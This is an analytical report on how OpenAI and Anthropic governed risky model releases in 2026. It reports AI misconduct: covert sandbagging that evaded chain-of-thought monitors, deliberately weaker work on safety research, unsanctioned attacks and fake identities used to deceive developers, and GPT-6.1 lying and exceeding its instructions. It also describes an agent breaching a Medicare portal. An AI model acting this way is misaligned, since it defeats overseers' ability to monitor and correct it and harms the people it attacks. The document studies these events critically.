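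OpenAI rated Astra above High, although it could have used an outside firm's results to argue against that rating. Astra solved 86 of the 226 hardest hacking challenges set by Irregular, a security firm, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI relied on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This counts against the worry that labs reinterpret their thresholds as soon as a model reaches them.

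Under the framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the decision still depended on judgement as well as the rating. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse advanced tasks, such as writing code that proves a security flaw can be exploited. It gave a small group of testers access to the more advanced abilities, and vetted defenders were to get access later. Everyone else got the model in stages, beginning with selected organisations, according to The Next Web (2026). Sam Altman said that the safety work had taken "some extra time", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

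The numbers show how much room there was for judgement. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten such prompts and each worked independently of the others:

Chance that at least one gets past the model's refusals = 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

OpenAI has other safeguards besides the refusals, including software that blocks dangerous answers and staff who ban accounts. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. Whether the safeguards together are "sufficient" depends on how well the others work and how much harm the company is willing to risk, and the framework gives no figure for either.

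Reviewers also knew that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. In one experiment, staff told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being noticed. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly 100% of the time. OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". But when staff told Astra to attack a decoy computer system, a monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack.

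The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Astra before the launch. It found that Astra could follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, which is how customers would use it. TSB had also gone ahead without a planned test, though OpenAI at least disclosed the gap publicly on launch day.

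According to the system card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the OpenAI leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The wording implies that the group and the leadership agreed, but OpenAI has not published the recommendation, any conditions attached to it or any dissent within the group.

### What happened after the launch

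On 28 September the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because it also attacked targets it had described as real.

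OpenAI's tests before the launch had suggested the opposite. The company had given models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to warn that a test without failures did not prove the model was reliable elsewhere.

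The contrast only weakly supports the prediction that experts are more cautious when they don't depend on the people who want a release. The two teams ran different tests, and AISI may have found more attacks simply because its simulations gave the model more opportunities.

Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, had said publicly that he was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety work it disliked. OpenAI confirmed part of this in November in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when staff presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed the difference. It is not known whether the Safety Advisory Group would have advised against the release if it had known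 this in September. The group did know that secret underperformance would be hard to detect, and OpenAI launched Astra with that warning attached.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. OpenAI said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

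OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of a lab refusing a release late in the process. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that customers were expecting the model to be much better at working without supervision. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson reported that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

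OpenAI gave up less by holding the model back than it might have, though, because its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for only 25 days. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a business that lost files to one would soon have complained. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain on the difficulty of keeping a model within its instructions while "avoiding laziness" when a task gets hard, which is as much a problem of product quality as of safety. The people responsible for sales may have had their own reasons to want the model held back. If so, the decision is weak evidence of what happens when safety and revenue conflict.

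The decision does not fit well with the prediction about thresholds. Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks delayed a release by a few weeks, while GPT-6.1's poor behaviour stopped one altogether, and the framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, not how honest it is. Judgement therefore seems to have restrained releases more than the threshold did. But the "bar" that GPT-6.1 missed may also have been fixed in advance, which would support the prediction. In the summer OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before staff can use it widely, and it may have set a similar test for release. Outsiders can't know unless OpenAI publishes the bar and the date it was set.

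OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. OpenAI had said that it would keep GPT-6.1's base model for later versions while it worked on the faults, so GPT-6.2 may be a repaired GPT-6.1. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cyberattacks and High for its ability to speed up AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6 Astra did not have the High rating for AI research.

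### Which body decided what

The table sets out what OpenAI made public about each body's part in the first three decisions.

| Decision in 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Management | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: slow the work on Astra | Role not stated | The company announced the decision without saying who made it | Role not stated |
| 3 September: release GPT-6 Astra | Made a recommendation | Determined that the safeguards were sufficient | Not credited with any part in that determination |
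| 28 September: withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Role not stated | The head of safety systems gave the reasons | Role not stated |

The Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release, but nothing OpenAI announced in August or September shows that it used this power or considered using it. Managers are supposed to brief the committee on major releases, so its members probably discussed GPT-6 Astra before the launch. They may have asked for the restrictions on cyberattack tasks, or told management that they would block the release of GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

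OpenAI's managers postponed one launch and cancelled another within two months. How they reached those decisions matters a good deal for the prediction that a body with only advisory power gives way when a launch is at stake. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended both decisions over product managers' objections, the two cases count against the prediction. If Altman and his deputies had already made up their minds after seeing the test results, nobody's advice conflicted with a launch and the prediction wasn't tested. If the committee threatened to use its veto, the cases show the effect of the power to stop a launch, and the advisory group's part in them may have been small.

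Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1, but that no private company should make it. Whoever decides at OpenAI has to weigh safety against the large rewards of having the best model on the market, and competitors may not be as careful. He wants governments to assess models before release. The White House was working on such a process in August, but companies that had seen the plan did not yet know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

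### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It did not release the model to the public and gave access only to organisations it had approved. In June it released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

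Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause development two months before it restricted Mythos. It still held back Mythos, a valuable product, for longer than OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical. A lab may therefore act more or less cautiously than its written commitments suggest. Restricting access is also different from pausing, because Anthropic could keep developing Mythos, earn money from approved customers and let defenders repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

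Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made this decision together, though Axios and Kobie attribute it only to the company. If the usual procedure applied, two executives restricted a major release without any outside body that could have required it. That fits the prediction that whether a lab has a safety committee is only weakly related to how often it holds models back. OpenAI has a board committee with that power and Anthropic has no equivalent, yet both restricted a dangerous model in the same year. But two labs are far too few to establish the pattern.

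Restricted access protects mainly against misuse by customers and less against a model's own behaviour. In an earlier set of cyber tests, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. An approved customer with good intentions could still have trouble with a model that exceeds its instructions.

### The breach that Australia heard about late

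In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that held data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The delay was at least 63 days, counting from 30 June to 1 September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

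No release was at stake, but the breach is a good test of escalation. The delay may have been a failure of monitoring, if OpenAI didn't notice the breach for most of the summer, or of escalation, if staff knew about it but had no clear rule about who should call a foreign government. Jackson writes that the company "seemingly" didn't bother to tell officials for weeks, so at least part of the delay probably came after somebody at OpenAI knew. The company has not published a timeline showing when its security staff, executives and directors learned of the breach.

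If the second cause was the main one, the case supports the prediction that problems without an owner reach senior people late. A breach of this kind involves the researchers who ran the agent, the security team, the lawyers and the staff who deal with governments, and each could reasonably have expected another to act. A reporting deadline would have made it harder to wait. Australian banks have 24 hours to tell APRA about a disruption that exceeds their limits, but that rule doesn't apply to an American AI company whose agent breaks into a government website.

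OpenAI was much quicker to share news that reflected well on it. In August it told the White House about Astra's delay without being asked, while Australia's government still knew nothing about the Medicare breach. It is easier to tell your own government that you are being careful than to tell another country's government that you have broken into its systems. An escalation rule is most useful for the second kind of disclosure, because nobody wants to make it.

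The breach also shows the limits of reviewing only releases. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and running in a test, and Jackson blames the wider series of incidents on OpenAI's failure to secure its models internally. Even a perfect review of every public launch would have given a committee no influence over what agents did inside the company in June. This is close to the prediction that most serious incidents involve uses nobody had reviewed. OpenAI's rules for Astra, which require monitoring and alignment tests before staff use the model widely, are a sensible response.

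### Stops that nobody hears about

Outsiders know about these cases because somebody chose to make them public. How each case was disclosed affects how far readers can treat the cases as representative.

| Event | How it became public |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India without approval | A former employee described it about 18 months later |
| Expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o | OpenAI disclosed them a week after the release, when it had already withdrawn the update |
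| Slower work on Astra | OpenAI announced it the morning after its conclusion |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | A newspaper reported it, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI told the government at least nine weeks later |

Labs generally publish quickly when a decision does them credit, while the public learns of embarrassing ones late or from somebody else. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is a partial exception. The company disclosed that testers had raised doubts, when it could have blamed the failure entirely on its standard tests. But users had already seen the model's flattery, so OpenAI had to give some explanation.

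The effect on the record can be large. Suppose a lab publishes 80% of the releases it stops, while outsiders learn about only 10% of the cases in which it overrides a warning. The public knows of four stops and one override:

Actual stops = 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5

Actual overrides = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

With these invented rates, the lab seems to heed four out of five warnings but actually heeds only one in three. Nobody outside the labs can estimate the real rates.

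The public record is also biased in the opposite direction, because some decisions to hold back never become known. A research manager may drop a risky training method because she expects the safety staff to object. No launch date slips and the model never gets a name, so no journalist asks about it. In the example, 15 such cases would raise the lab's true record to 20 out of 30. OpenAI mentioned similar decisions in its September announcement, when it said it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. It probably would never have mentioned them if it hadn't been explaining a much larger pause.

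Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can also serve as advertising, because customers and investors may take it to mean that the model is powerful. OpenAI had already called an early GPT model too dangerous to release in 2019. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of advertising GPT-6.1 in the same way, but he doubted the accusation, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The accusation is also weaker because OpenAI admitted that the model was deceptive and disobedient, traits that would make companies less willing to trust it with their work.

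OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty without revealing anything useful to attackers or rivals. Each year, it could publish how many models and major updates the Safety Advisory Group reviewed, how often the group recommended delay or further safeguards, how often management followed those recommendations, and how often the Safety and Security Committee intervened. The count should include every model from the time it is first proposed to the group, even if it never got a launch date. It would still miss projects that staff abandoned before seeking review, as the same count would at a bank.
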